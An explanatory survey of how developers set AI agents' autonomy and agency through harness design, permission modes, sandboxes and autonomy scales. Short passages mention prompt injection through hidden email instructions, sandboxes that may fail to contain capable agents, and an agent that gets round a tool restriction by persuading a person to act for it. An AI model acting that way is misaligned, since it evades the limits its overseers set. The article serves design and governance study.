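# Design techniques that set the autonomy and agency of AI agents

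## What autonomy and agency mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that uses tools to act in an environment, such as by searching files, running programs, sending messages or making payments. Autonomy is the extent to which its developers let it act without involving its user. Agency is what the agent can perceive and affect. Developers set much of both in the harness, the software around the model.

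To see where those settings are, suppose someone asks an email assistant to tell Dana that Thursday's meeting is cancelled and to offer another time. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, the request, and a list of tools for reading the calendar, searching mail and sending mail. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description and the parameters it accepts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows the entry for a tool called "shell" in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The tool runs a command, and its parameters are the command, a working directory and a time limit.

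The model processes the prompt and returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the calendar for the coming week. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model can only "express the intent to call a tool", so the harness must carry out the call. The harness checks the request against its rules, finds that reading the calendar needs no permission, runs the code and appends the result to the prompt. Then it queries the model again. This time the model requests the sending tool, with Dana's address and two free slots. Sending requires the user's approval, so the harness shows the user the draft first. Once the user approves, the harness sends the mail, appends the confirmation and queries the model a third time. The model now writes a short message to the user without a tool call, which ends the loop.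 Codex runs the same cycle, and Bolin notes that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

Removing the sending tool would lower this assistant's agency, because it couldn't send mail even with approval. If it kept the tool but no longer needed approval, it would have more autonomy, because it could send mail without anyone checking it.

### Agents, harnesses and users

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives two companies' definitions. For OpenAI, agents are "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". For Anthropic, they are systems in which a language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. Both definitions make independence part of being an agent, so a closely supervised agent sounds like a contradiction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) leaves independence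 out and defines an agent as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models and acts in an environment. Under this definition, how independently the agent acts is a separate choice for the designer.

"Harness" is just as loose. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, treats an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, asks for more and sets four necessary conditions:

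- a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation
- an interface through which the model can perceive and alter an environment
- active management of what enters and leaves the model's context
- at least one control mechanism that does not rely on the model's obedience

Macedo's fourth condition captures an important difference between instructions and enforced limits. Codex puts a message in the prompt that describes the limits on files and network access and tells the model when to ask for permission. That message works only if the model complies, whereas an enforced limit holds either way. According to Bolin, though, the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions. The fourth condition is awkward as part of the definition of "harness", because a loop that ran every requested command unchecked would count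 as having no harness, when it is better described as having a harness set to the highest autonomy. Defining the harness broadly, as everything except the model, avoids this problem. Some writers use a narrower definition. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails, and lists tools and environment as separate components.

The user is whoever issues the initial request, which for Feng and colleagues can be a person or another AI system. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to an agent with specialist knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

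### Autonomy

Feng and colleagues adapt a definition from robotics, where autonomy is the ability to run for a long period without a human operator. They define it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". The word "designed" makes autonomy something developers choose rather than a property of the system. User involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision, so they grade autonomy in five levels. None of this implies that an agent has a will of its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, restricts "autonomy" to technical automation without a human in the loop and explicitly excludes independent volition.

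Under Feng's definition, the user can be an AI system, so a sub-agent that must ask its coordinating agent before every step has low autonomy, even if no person has looked at the system for a week. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), which discusses regulated settings such as public offices, measures human involvement instead. By that measure, handing a step to a sub-agent raises autonomy, because a person used to do it. This measure is better when the concern is whether a person will catch a mistake. The two measures mostly agree for a system as a whole, since a person usually makes the first request.

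### Agency

Feng and colleagues borrow their definition of agency from philosophy and psychology, where scholars generally understand it as the capacity to act intentionally. They say an agent has agency if it can form an intention for an action and carry that action out. They acknowledge in a footnote that some people doubt whether artificial agents can form true intentions, and they read "intention" broadly, as an impetus for action. This avoids the dispute, but the first half of the definition then excludes little, since even a thermostat has an impetus for action in roughly this sense.

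Safin and Balta leave intention out of their working definition of agency. They define agency as what a system can perceive and affect, which depends on its tools and the information it can access. For example, an email assistant with no access to the calendar can write to someone to propose a meeting but cannot tell which times are free. Safin and Balta also count reversibility as part of agency, because whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

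An auditor can establish an AI agent's agency by listing its tools, permissions and data sources, without taking any view on machine minds. A developer can change each of these.

The operational definition leaves out the forming of intentions, in the ordinary sense of working out what to do. If two assistants have identical tools, but one follows a fixed script while the other makes a plan and revises it when something fails, they have the same agency under this definition. Some authors consider that difference the main thing. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) reserves "agency" for autonomy combined with intentionality, goal-directedness and adaptive behaviour, so a language-model agent carrying out assigned tasks has autonomy but lacks agency. In that usage, removing a tool would not lower agency. Safin and Balta treat planning and memory as separate parameters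 of a deployment, alongside the choice of model. This seems the right trade-off for a designer who wants to know what a given change will do.

Safin and Balta define agency relative to the task, so a new tool counts only if it widens what the system can accomplish for that task. By this rule, a delete tool adds no agency to an assistant whose job is to summarise mail. This is a weakness in the definition, because an email may contain hidden instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection, and Anthropic points out that a successful attacker can do more when the agent has more tools. For judging risk, it makes more sense to count everything the agent can reach, whether or not the task requires it. Safin and Balta seem to assume this themselves when they advise revoking tools that exceed what a task warrants.

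### Capability

Capability is how well an agent performs tasks, and developers usually measure it with benchmarks. A more capable model might help the email assistant write better replies and misread fewer dates, but the assistant would still have the same three tools and wait for approval before sending.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework from ExxonMobil, compares this to employment, where an employee may be fully able to do a job alone and still need someone's approval first. In the framework, an assessment of what the agent can do sets an upper limit on its autonomy. Risk, reversibility and accountability then determine how far below that limit it should operate. Feng and colleagues hold that autonomy can be designed independently of capability, and note that an agent with limited capability can run alone if the task is simple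 and well scoped. They conclude that capability benchmarks alone cannot measure autonomy.

Usage data provide some support for the distinction between autonomy and capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, but if autonomy depended only on capability, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic notes that turn length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a better model may finish the same work faster.

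### A calculator and a cautious generalist

Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between agency and autonomy with two agents. The first has low agency because it can call a calculator but cannot browse the web. It has high autonomy because it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of calculations without supervision. The second has higher agency because it has many tools, but lower autonomy because it asks its user for feedback to check that its next actions are good.

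The calculator example works because a designer can change the agent's autonomy or agency separately. Letting the agent write its results into the company's accounts increases its agency while it remains unsupervised. If it must instead wait for a person to confirm every sum, it has less autonomy but can affect the same things. The example also casts doubt on Zheng's upper bound. Zheng's lowest capability level, which covers simple models and tools that return results when called, permits only the lowest autonomy level, in which a person triggers every run. A calculator agent working unattended would break that rule without doing harm. This is probably because Zheng's autonomy levels also rise with the scope of the work, from a single task to a whole organisation, and so partly reflect agency.

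The many-tool agent is a less clear case, because asking the user is itself an action, often taken through a tool. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* mentions a tool for asking the user questions. Adding such a tool lowers the agent's autonomy, because it involves the user, but it also widens what the agent can perceive to include what the user knows. If the harness forces the agent to pause and ask, the pause will happen, but if the model only tends to ask, the agent's autonomy depends on a tendency learned in training, which a different model may not have.

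So autonomy and agency can vary separately, although one change can affect both. Some combinations may not be sensible, and Safin and Balta argue that an agent with high autonomy should have restricted agency.

### Architectural tactics

Safin and Balta call the techniques for moving an agent along these axes "architectural tactics", a term from software engineering. In the "Introducing Tactics" section of *Software Architecture in Practice*, Bass, Clements and Kazman (2003) define a tactic as "a design decision that influences the control of a quality attribute response". A quality attribute is a property such as availability, security or performance, and the response is how the system behaves in that respect when something happens to it. They give the example of redundancy. Running a second copy of a component raises availability because the copy can take over after a failure. The copies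 usually have to be kept synchronised, which requires another tactic. Patterns are larger designs that combine several tactics.

Bachmann, Bass and Nord (2007), in *Modifiability Tactics*, add that an engineer can identify a tactic by the direction in which it moves a property, without predicting the amount. For example, an engineer can know before measuring anything that shortening the average time a server spends on a request will reduce delay. Similarly, requiring approval lowers an agent's autonomy, though nobody can say by how much. The analogy is imperfect because more availability is normally better, other things equal, while a designer may want to avoid more autonomy. Designers of agents therefore need tactics that lower autonomy as well as tactics that raise it.

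Safin and Balta describe six tactics as illustrative examples: checkpoints, escalation, delegation, tool provisioning, tool fencing and write staging. The other entries in the table are common techniques. Each technique's place in the table depends on whether it changes which actions the agent can take or how a person is involved in them.

| Technique | Axis | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint: a pause for a person at a fixed step | Autonomy | Lowers |
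| Automated reviewer: a separate model approves or blocks actions | Autonomy | Raises, where it replaces a person |
| Delegation: a sub-agent takes over part of the task | Autonomy | Raises, where it replaces a person |
| Tool provisioning: adding or removing tools | Agency | Raises or lowers |
| Tool fencing: limiting a tool's targets or parameter values | Agency | Lowers |
| Sandbox: an enforced boundary on files, network and processes | Agency | Lowers |
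| Standing rule: allow, ask or never, decided in advance | Both | "Allow" raises autonomy and "ask" lowers it; "never" lowers agency |
| Write staging: changes go to a draft first | Agency | Lowers |
| Escalation: the agent itself stops and asks | Autonomy | Lowers |
| Feedback: information that changes later behaviour or permissions | Mainly autonomy | Raises or lowers |
| Monitoring, with the power to interrupt | Autonomy | Lowers slightly |

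In its Claude Code glossary, Anthropic uses "checkpoint" to mean a saved state that a user can return to, not a pause for approval.

### One model, several positions

Because these tactics apply to the harness, one model can have very different autonomy and agency in different products, or in the same product on different days. Safin and Balta give the example of a model that has read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent infrastructure, describes the level of autonomy as a configurable parameter of the harness, which operators can adjust for each task and tool without changing the model.

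Claude Code lets users change some of the agent's autonomy and agency with a keyboard shortcut. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. In "accept edits" mode, it edits files and runs common file commands without asking, but still asks about other commands. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions in place of the user and blocks the risky ones. Plan mode affects agency as well as autonomy, because the agent explores the code and proposes a plan but doesn't edit the source files. Current versions start terminal sessions in auto mode, whereas in February 2026 the default settings required a person to approve each action. The same model therefore now has more autonomy by default.

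*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) claims that the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. This is about right for what an agent can perceive and affect, but it overstates the harness's role in autonomy, which also depends on how the model is trained. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, and it found that Claude checked in with its user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. A developer who swaps the model and changes no other settings may still get an agent that checks in more or less often.

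## Scales that grade autonomy

A designer needs a scale to compare how much autonomy two settings give an agent. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, built an early one for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the scales now used for AI back through driving automation to the undersea-vehicle scale.

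### From undersea vehicles to AI

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were not available, so engineers had to divide the work between the operator and a computer. Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways to divide it. The list below roughly follows the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

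1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and the computer determines whether to inform the person.
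10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

An email assistant that waits for its user to approve a draft is at level 5 for sending mail. Level 5 is often called "human in the loop", and level 6 "human on the loop". Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, so which of these levels an AI agent is at depends mostly on its logging and notifications.

Because a computer can take over just part of a task, Parasuraman and colleagues also grade four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The email assistant would score high on the first two because it reads the calendar and finds free times without asking, but low on acting because it can't send anything without approval. They advise designers to choose the grades mainly by their effect on the person's performance,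 and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its mistakes.

The car industry grades automation on a single scale, SAE International's J3016 standard, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the levels. At level 1 the system assists with steering, and at level 2 with both steering and acceleration. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a person has to take over if it can't continue. At level 4 the system handles that situation too, and at level 5 it can do so in any environment. Moving from level 4 to level 5 therefore widens where the car can drive, which for an AI agent would count as agency, but doesn't change the person's role.

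Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues brought levels of autonomy to AI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Their main scale grades capability toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a separate scale grades autonomy by how people and AI work together. At level 0 people use no AI, and at levels 1 to 5 the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but people don't have to use them. For example, a driving school may want a fully manual car even when self-driving cars are widespread. Each level brings its own risks, such as over-trust when the AI is a consultant and concentration of power when it is an agent.

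### Feng's five user roles

Feng and colleagues grade the user's role instead of the AI's, so their labels are easy to confuse with Morris's. Morris uses "consultant" for an AI that helps only when asked (level 2), while Feng uses it for a user whose advice is sought by an agent that does most of the work (level 3).

Feng and colleagues place one agent at each of the five levels without changing its model, tools or environment. The agent can browse the web, operate a graphical interface, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with its user. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

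At level 1, the user is an operator and does the planning. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code completions when the user starts analysing a dataset. It doesn't judge which data sources are more reliable unless the user asks. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, and people who want to learn a skill.

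At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly. The user assigns the agent to read and summarise reports, and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. They work in parallel and can put their findings in a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any point if it gets stuck in a loop or invents references.

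At level 3 the user is a consultant, and may no longer be able to take over or edit the agent's work. The user requests changes by message, for example to postpone the quantitative analysis until the research questions are ready. The agent does most of the work, but asks which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can pause the agent and have it redo earlier steps.

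At level 4 the user is an approver. Before the work starts, the user can list actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It chooses its own datasets and contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval. If an analysis tool requires an access key the user doesn't have, the agent changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and waits for a yes or no. A level 3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

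At level 5, the user is an observer who receives a finished report with code and charts. The agent works around every obstacle by itself. Feng and colleagues say the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They say these agents may be justified when the material is so complex that a user would introduce errors, or when the agent works in a closed environment such as a simulation.

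The table gives the controls that Feng and colleagues require at each level, and where they placed products and research systems in June 2025.

| User's role | Control the user keeps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work; invokes or approves each action | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot, IdeaSynth |
| 2. Collaborator | Can take over or hand back work; sees shared progress | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa, Co-Gym |
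| 3. Consultant | Gives detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4. Approver | Approves consequential actions; sets the conditions for asking | SWE-agent, Manus, Devin |
| 5. Observer | Reads logs; has an emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Despite its name, OpenAI's Operator is at level 2, because its user can take control and hand it back.

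This scale has a gap between levels 4 and 5. Levels 1 to 4 mostly describe how much the agent involves its user, but level 5 also requires that the user has no way to step in except the off-switch. An agent that never asks for anything but accepts new instructions at any time fits neither level. A coding agent with its permission prompts turned off works roughly like this. Its developer could move it to level 5 by removing the user's ability to interrupt it, even if no user had ever done so.

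The two AI scales also differ at level 5, where Morris and colleagues expect an AI to know when to consult people, whereas Feng's agent can't consult anyone. In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", and thought these assistants would probably need AI that outperforms nearly all skilled people. Feng's two level 5 examples were far less capable than that. This supports Feng's view that developers can choose autonomy separately from capability, though a research system that runs unattended is not the same as an assistant people can rely on.

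### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels in "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To obtain one, a developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will not exceed a certain level. Autonomy cases are based on safety cases, which are similar arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The independent body would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that government institutes, nonprofits such as the evaluation group METR, or companies could serve as the independent body. If the developer later added a tool that could change a database, the agent would need a new certificate.

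Other developers could read the certificate before combining agents into a larger system. In a team of only level 1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions. A team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard for people to steer or debug. Feng and colleagues also want certificates to improve AI companies' safety frameworks. Some of these frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. They point out that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money is about as risky.

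One proposed way to find an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it doesn't, a person or another AI system provides approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level. Testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

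This test doesn't fit Feng's definition of autonomy very well, because it can measure capability instead. Suppose a developer lets a mediocre agent run unattended, with no approval steps. If the agent fails alone but succeeds once a user gives advice, it is rated level 3, although in actual use it would carry on without advice. That rating is too low, which is dangerous because a certificate is supposed to set an upper limit on autonomy. A certifier would have to check separately whether anything in the harness makes the agent stop and ask.

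### Scoring an agent from its code

Cihon and colleagues look for this kind of setting. They score an agent by reading the code that runs it, which is cheaper than running the agent and can't cause harm. They tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and on ten applications that use it.

The scale has five attributes with three grades each. Two attributes concern impact: the actions an agent can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the agents in a system interact, how often they consult a person, and what people can observe. Many grades correspond to a particular setting. For example, AutoGen's "human_input_mode" can make an agent seek input after every step, continue until someone ends the run, or never wait for a person. Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a Docker container, which isolates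 it from the rest of the machine.

Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy grade for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user. Eight got the highest grade for actions. Developers mostly kept the framework's default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults strongly influences how autonomous agents are. One exception was Composio, which consistently ran code outside the container.

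Three researchers rated the applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.67 for how agents interact and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions. Cihon and colleagues say agreement on actions was low because developers can add custom tools or other frameworks, which makes the code harder to review. Kappa also tends to be low when most items belong in one category, as they did here, which may partly explain the score.

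The method has trouble with multi-agent systems. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent involves a person while the sub-agents that carry out the work do not. A reviewer who only checks for a person in the loop would miss this difference. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary test, but object that it can't capture how an agent and its user interact. For instance, the code doesn't show how often the model asks questions.

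### Grading authority

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, grade what an agent has the authority to do. They distinguish four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, breaking it into sub-tasks, starting new tasks without an outside trigger, and changing how the people and agents work together. This gives five levels:

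- AL0, a passive tool, has none of these.
- AL1 can make suggestions, but someone else produces the result.
- AL2 can carry out tasks that others assign.
- AL3 can also break tasks down and start new ones, with human approval for critical decisions.
- AL4 can also change the workflow and its participants, under human oversight.

Hasan and colleagues match AL0 to level 1 of the 1978 scale, AL1 to levels 2–4, AL2 to levels 5–6, AL3 to levels 6–7, and AL4 to levels 8–10. They offer this only as a rough guide, and the match is weakest at the top. For example, an agent that reorganises a whole project but reports every change to a person would be at AL4 but only at level 7 on the 1978 scale.

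The five levels also leave out most coding agents, which break a request into steps on their own but don't start working until someone asks. These agents have more authority than AL2 allows but lack AL3's authority to start tasks without a trigger. The written description of AL3 reduces this mismatch by mentioning only sub-tasks within the assigned work. Reporting the four kinds of authority separately would be simpler.

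*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks a system higher as its user provides less input and its developers write less of the code. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) grades autonomy by what can be observed from outside, which would be useful to someone who can't inspect the code.

| Scale | What it measures | What raises the level |
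|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Decision authority | The computer decides more and reports less |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Decision authority, for each of four functions | More automation of that function |
| SAE J3016 | Division of driving, and environment | The system drives, handles failures and works in more places |
| Morris and colleagues | Style of interaction, linked to capability | The AI takes more of the lead |
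| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The agent involves its user less |
| Feng's assisted evaluation | Observed behaviour, mixed with capability | The agent succeeds with less help |
| Cihon and colleagues | Settings in the code | Wider reach or weaker oversight |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Control over the program | Less user input and less developer-written code |
| Hasan and colleagues | Decision authority | The agent can plan, start and reorganise work |
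| *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* | Observed behaviour | More autonomous behaviour, as seen from outside |

A "level 3" therefore means little without the name of the scale. Depending on the scale, it can describe a car that may need its driver to take over, an AI that works as an equal partner, or an agent that asks its user for advice. *TrustX* avoids the problem by adopting Feng's levels unchanged, and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

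### The case against ladders

Some critics reject levels of autonomy altogether. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, urged it in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) to abandon the debate over levels. The Board still wanted the military to use more autonomy, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. It defined autonomy as a capability that lets "a particular action of a system" be automatic or, within limits, self-governing, a definition Bornstein (2015) quotes in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. The objection to levels fits this definition. If autonomy belongs to particular actions, a single level for a whole machine has no clear meaning. The Board instead recommended a framework with three facets, one of which is the scope of control.

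Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, responded to the Board's report with a broader critique. Two of the myths they reject are that autonomy has only one dimension and that it has clearly separate levels. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A scale that combines the two can't show when an agent has much of one and little of the other. An agent wastes its user's time if it could do a job alone but must ask at every step, and it is dangerous if it is free to act but not competent.

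Models based on levels of automation predict that more automation helps while everything works, but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) drew on research in realistic settings, such as nuclear control rooms, to question whether this trade-off from laboratory tasks holds in complex work. They also questioned whether levels are much use to designers if it doesn't.

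Defenders of levels reply that the trade-off has experimental support. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task with different divisions of work. Automating the execution of actions helped most in normal conditions, but people who had no part in execution recovered less well when the automation failed. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found a similar trade-off, with harm most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. These results suggest that both the degree of automation and the function automated matter, which supports the four-part scale of 2000 better than a single scale of levels. None of the experiments involved language-model agents, whose users may check a task once an hour instead of watching a display.

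The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected in 2020 that a ladder treats control as a fixed quantity, so that the person must lose whatever the computer gains. He argued that high automation and high human control can exist together, which Morris and colleagues consider compatible with their own scale. Whether he is right depends on what "control" includes. A user can't approve every action of an agent and also leave it to work alone, but can set firm limits beforehand, inspect the work at any time, stop it and undo the result, while the agent takes hundreds of steps unassisted. Sheridan and Verplank's scale doesn't measure these forms of control, because it covers only who makes a decision and who hears about it.

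A practical defence of these scales is that regulators and buyers want a simple label, and the SAE levels show that an industry can organise itself around one. Sheridan, however, remarked in 2000 that people had taken an earlier set of published levels more seriously than expected. Labels also become outdated when people change how they work. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by Osmani, discusses a popular ladder by the programmer Steve Yegge, which runs from using no AI to building a system that coordinates many agents. Osmani considers it a fairly good guide for early 2026, but says it measures trust in a single agent, while some people may now run hundreds or thousands.

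### An agent that changes level between steps

The email assistant's level on these scales can change within a single task. When the user asks it to cancel a meeting with Dana and find another time, the user plays four of Feng's five roles in about a minute. The assistant reads the calendar without asking permission, so the user is an observer. It then asks whether mornings or afternoons are better, which makes the user a consultant. The user acts as a collaborator when rewriting the second sentence of the assistant's draft, and as an approver when approving the message.

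Feng and colleagues would probably classify this assistant by the most involved role it gives its user, since they say that agents at lower levels also ask for the approvals that a level 4 agent needs. That would put it at level 2. It would stay there even if the developer added a tool that deletes mail without asking, because the user would still collaborate on drafts. A certificate that sets an upper limit on autonomy would instead need to grade the agent by the least supervised action that could do harm.

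Hasan and colleagues let an agent's level change with the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration. In their example, several agents help a person write and rank software requirements. The developer and tester agents are at AL1 while they only make suggestions and another agent writes the requirements. They move to AL2 when each produces its own ranking. This approach handles changes between tasks, but to apply it to the email assistant, a designer would have to treat reading, drafting and sending as separate tasks.

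Scoring from code has a similar problem. Cihon's method gives an application with mixed settings the middle grade, which doesn't show which actions need a person's approval. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval. Even Parasuraman's four functions don't solve this, because sending and deleting mail are both "acting", and the assistant asks before only one of them.

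The 1978 scale works best here, as long as a designer applies it to one type of action at a time. Reading the calendar would be at level 8, sending mail at level 5, and deleting mail at level 1 if only the user may do it. This gives a list instead of a single number, but the list closely resembles the allow, ask and never rules that a harness can enforce. If the user switches to a more permissive mode halfway through, the designer can see which entries change.

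## Scales that grade agency, and classifications with several axes

Autonomy scales mostly leave out what an agent can act on. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role, and an agent that stops only for approvals is at level 4 whether it formats documents or runs a payroll. Safin and Balta adapted these levels and added a separate scale for agency.

### Five levels of agency

Safin and Balta designed their scale for regulated settings, so most of their examples come from public offices.

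1. A model-only system works from text that someone supplies. An official pastes in a document, gets a plain-language summary and copies it into another system by hand.
2. An internal agent also has safe local tools, such as code that runs in a sandbox. It might check a draft form for missing fields and conflicting dates.
3. A read-only agent can consult outside sources but can't change them. It might search a case-law database and return a memo with citations.
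4. A reversible-write agent can change outside systems where mistakes are cheap to undo. It might create a pending case note that a caseworker can amend before submission.
5. A committed-write agent can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments. If it submits the wrong filing, reversing that takes a formal cancellation or an appeal.

Each level usually includes the abilities of the levels below it.

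Safin and Balta define agency relative to the task, so an assistant with the same tools could be at level 3 when its job is to summarise mail and at level 4 when its job is to draft replies in the user's mailbox. A redundant tool, such as a second search engine that finds the same pages, doesn't raise the level.

Requiring approval doesn't lower an agent's level. An agent that submits filings only after an official signs off is still at level 5, because the approval doesn't make a submitted filing any easier to withdraw. Safin and Balta judge reversibility by how the tool works and how hard a rollback would be in practice.

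They don't apply this rule very consistently. In one worked example, an agent classifies incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They rate the sending at level 4 and add that the human recipients provide "a natural error-correction layer". But a recipient who catches a mistake is a form of human involvement, which is supposed to belong to the other axis. Elsewhere, their example of high agency is sending a formal notification. Both ratings can be right if the harm from a mistake depends on who gets the message, in which case the sending tool alone doesn't determine the level. For example, a colleague can forward a misdirected receipt, but sending someone's tax details to a stranger can't be undone.

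### Medical records, computing power and persuasion

The levels don't distinguish public data from confidential data. An agent that only reads patients' medical records is at level 3, while one that adds editable comments to a draft press release is at level 4, although a fault in the second would matter far less. Safin and Balta treat data protection law as an external limit on what an agent may access. Two read-only tools are also enough to cause a leak that nobody can reverse. If the medical agent can also fetch web pages, its request to an outside server can include a patient's name.

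A sandboxed agent with enormous computing power is at level 2, below an agent that can look up the weather. The sandboxed agent might spend months searching for flaws in widely used software without touching an external system. The low level is reasonable only while the sandbox holds and nobody uses the results. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warns that existing sandboxes may not contain highly capable agents. Level 2 requires the local tools to be safe, so a designer has to establish that before using the level.

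An agent that only writes persuasive text is at level 1 if someone else sends the text. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly gives low agency to systems that produce outputs without acting in the world. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) explains that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause harm directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give persuasion more weight. They rate ChatGPT-3.5, which has no tools, 2 out of 5 for its power to affect the world, because its answers can influence how people think and decide.

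The low grade seems fair when one user reads a draft critically before sending it. It seems less fair when thousands of people read the text and none of them knows its source. An agent can also get around a restriction on its tools by persuading people. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that isn't allowed to take some action but is allowed to send email, and convinces another person to take the action for it. Sending the email might count as level 4, but its result could be as hard to reverse as anything at level 5.

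### One ladder for two properties

Safin and Balta say that access to information limits an agent as much as its range of actions does. Yet only the step from level 2 to level 3 is about information, while the two higher levels are about writing.

The ladder works well when developers add tools in that order, as they might for an assistant that first does research, later drafts and eventually submits. It works badly for a payment agent that receives an amount and an account number and transfers the money, because that agent is at level 5 but perceives almost nothing. An agent that reads every record in a hospital perceives far more but can't change anything.

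Two properties give only a partial order. One agent has more agency than another if it has at least as much of both properties and more of one. If each agent has more of a different property, as here, the definition doesn't rank them. A single ladder still has to rank them, and this one always gives priority to the power to act.

A designer could avoid the problem by giving an agent two grades, one for the sensitivity of what it can read and one for how hard its changes would be to undo. The hospital agent would be at the top of the first scale and the bottom of the second. Two grades are less convenient than a single number, but read access and write access are usually separate settings.

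### Four dimensions instead of two

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of AI agents from computer science and drew four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They grade each property from 0 to 5. Their autonomy scale adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation.

Efficacy is the closest to what Safin and Balta call agency. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. In a simulated environment, the agent's actions stay inside a contained space. In a mediated one, they affect the world only through people. In a physical one, the agent acts on objects directly.

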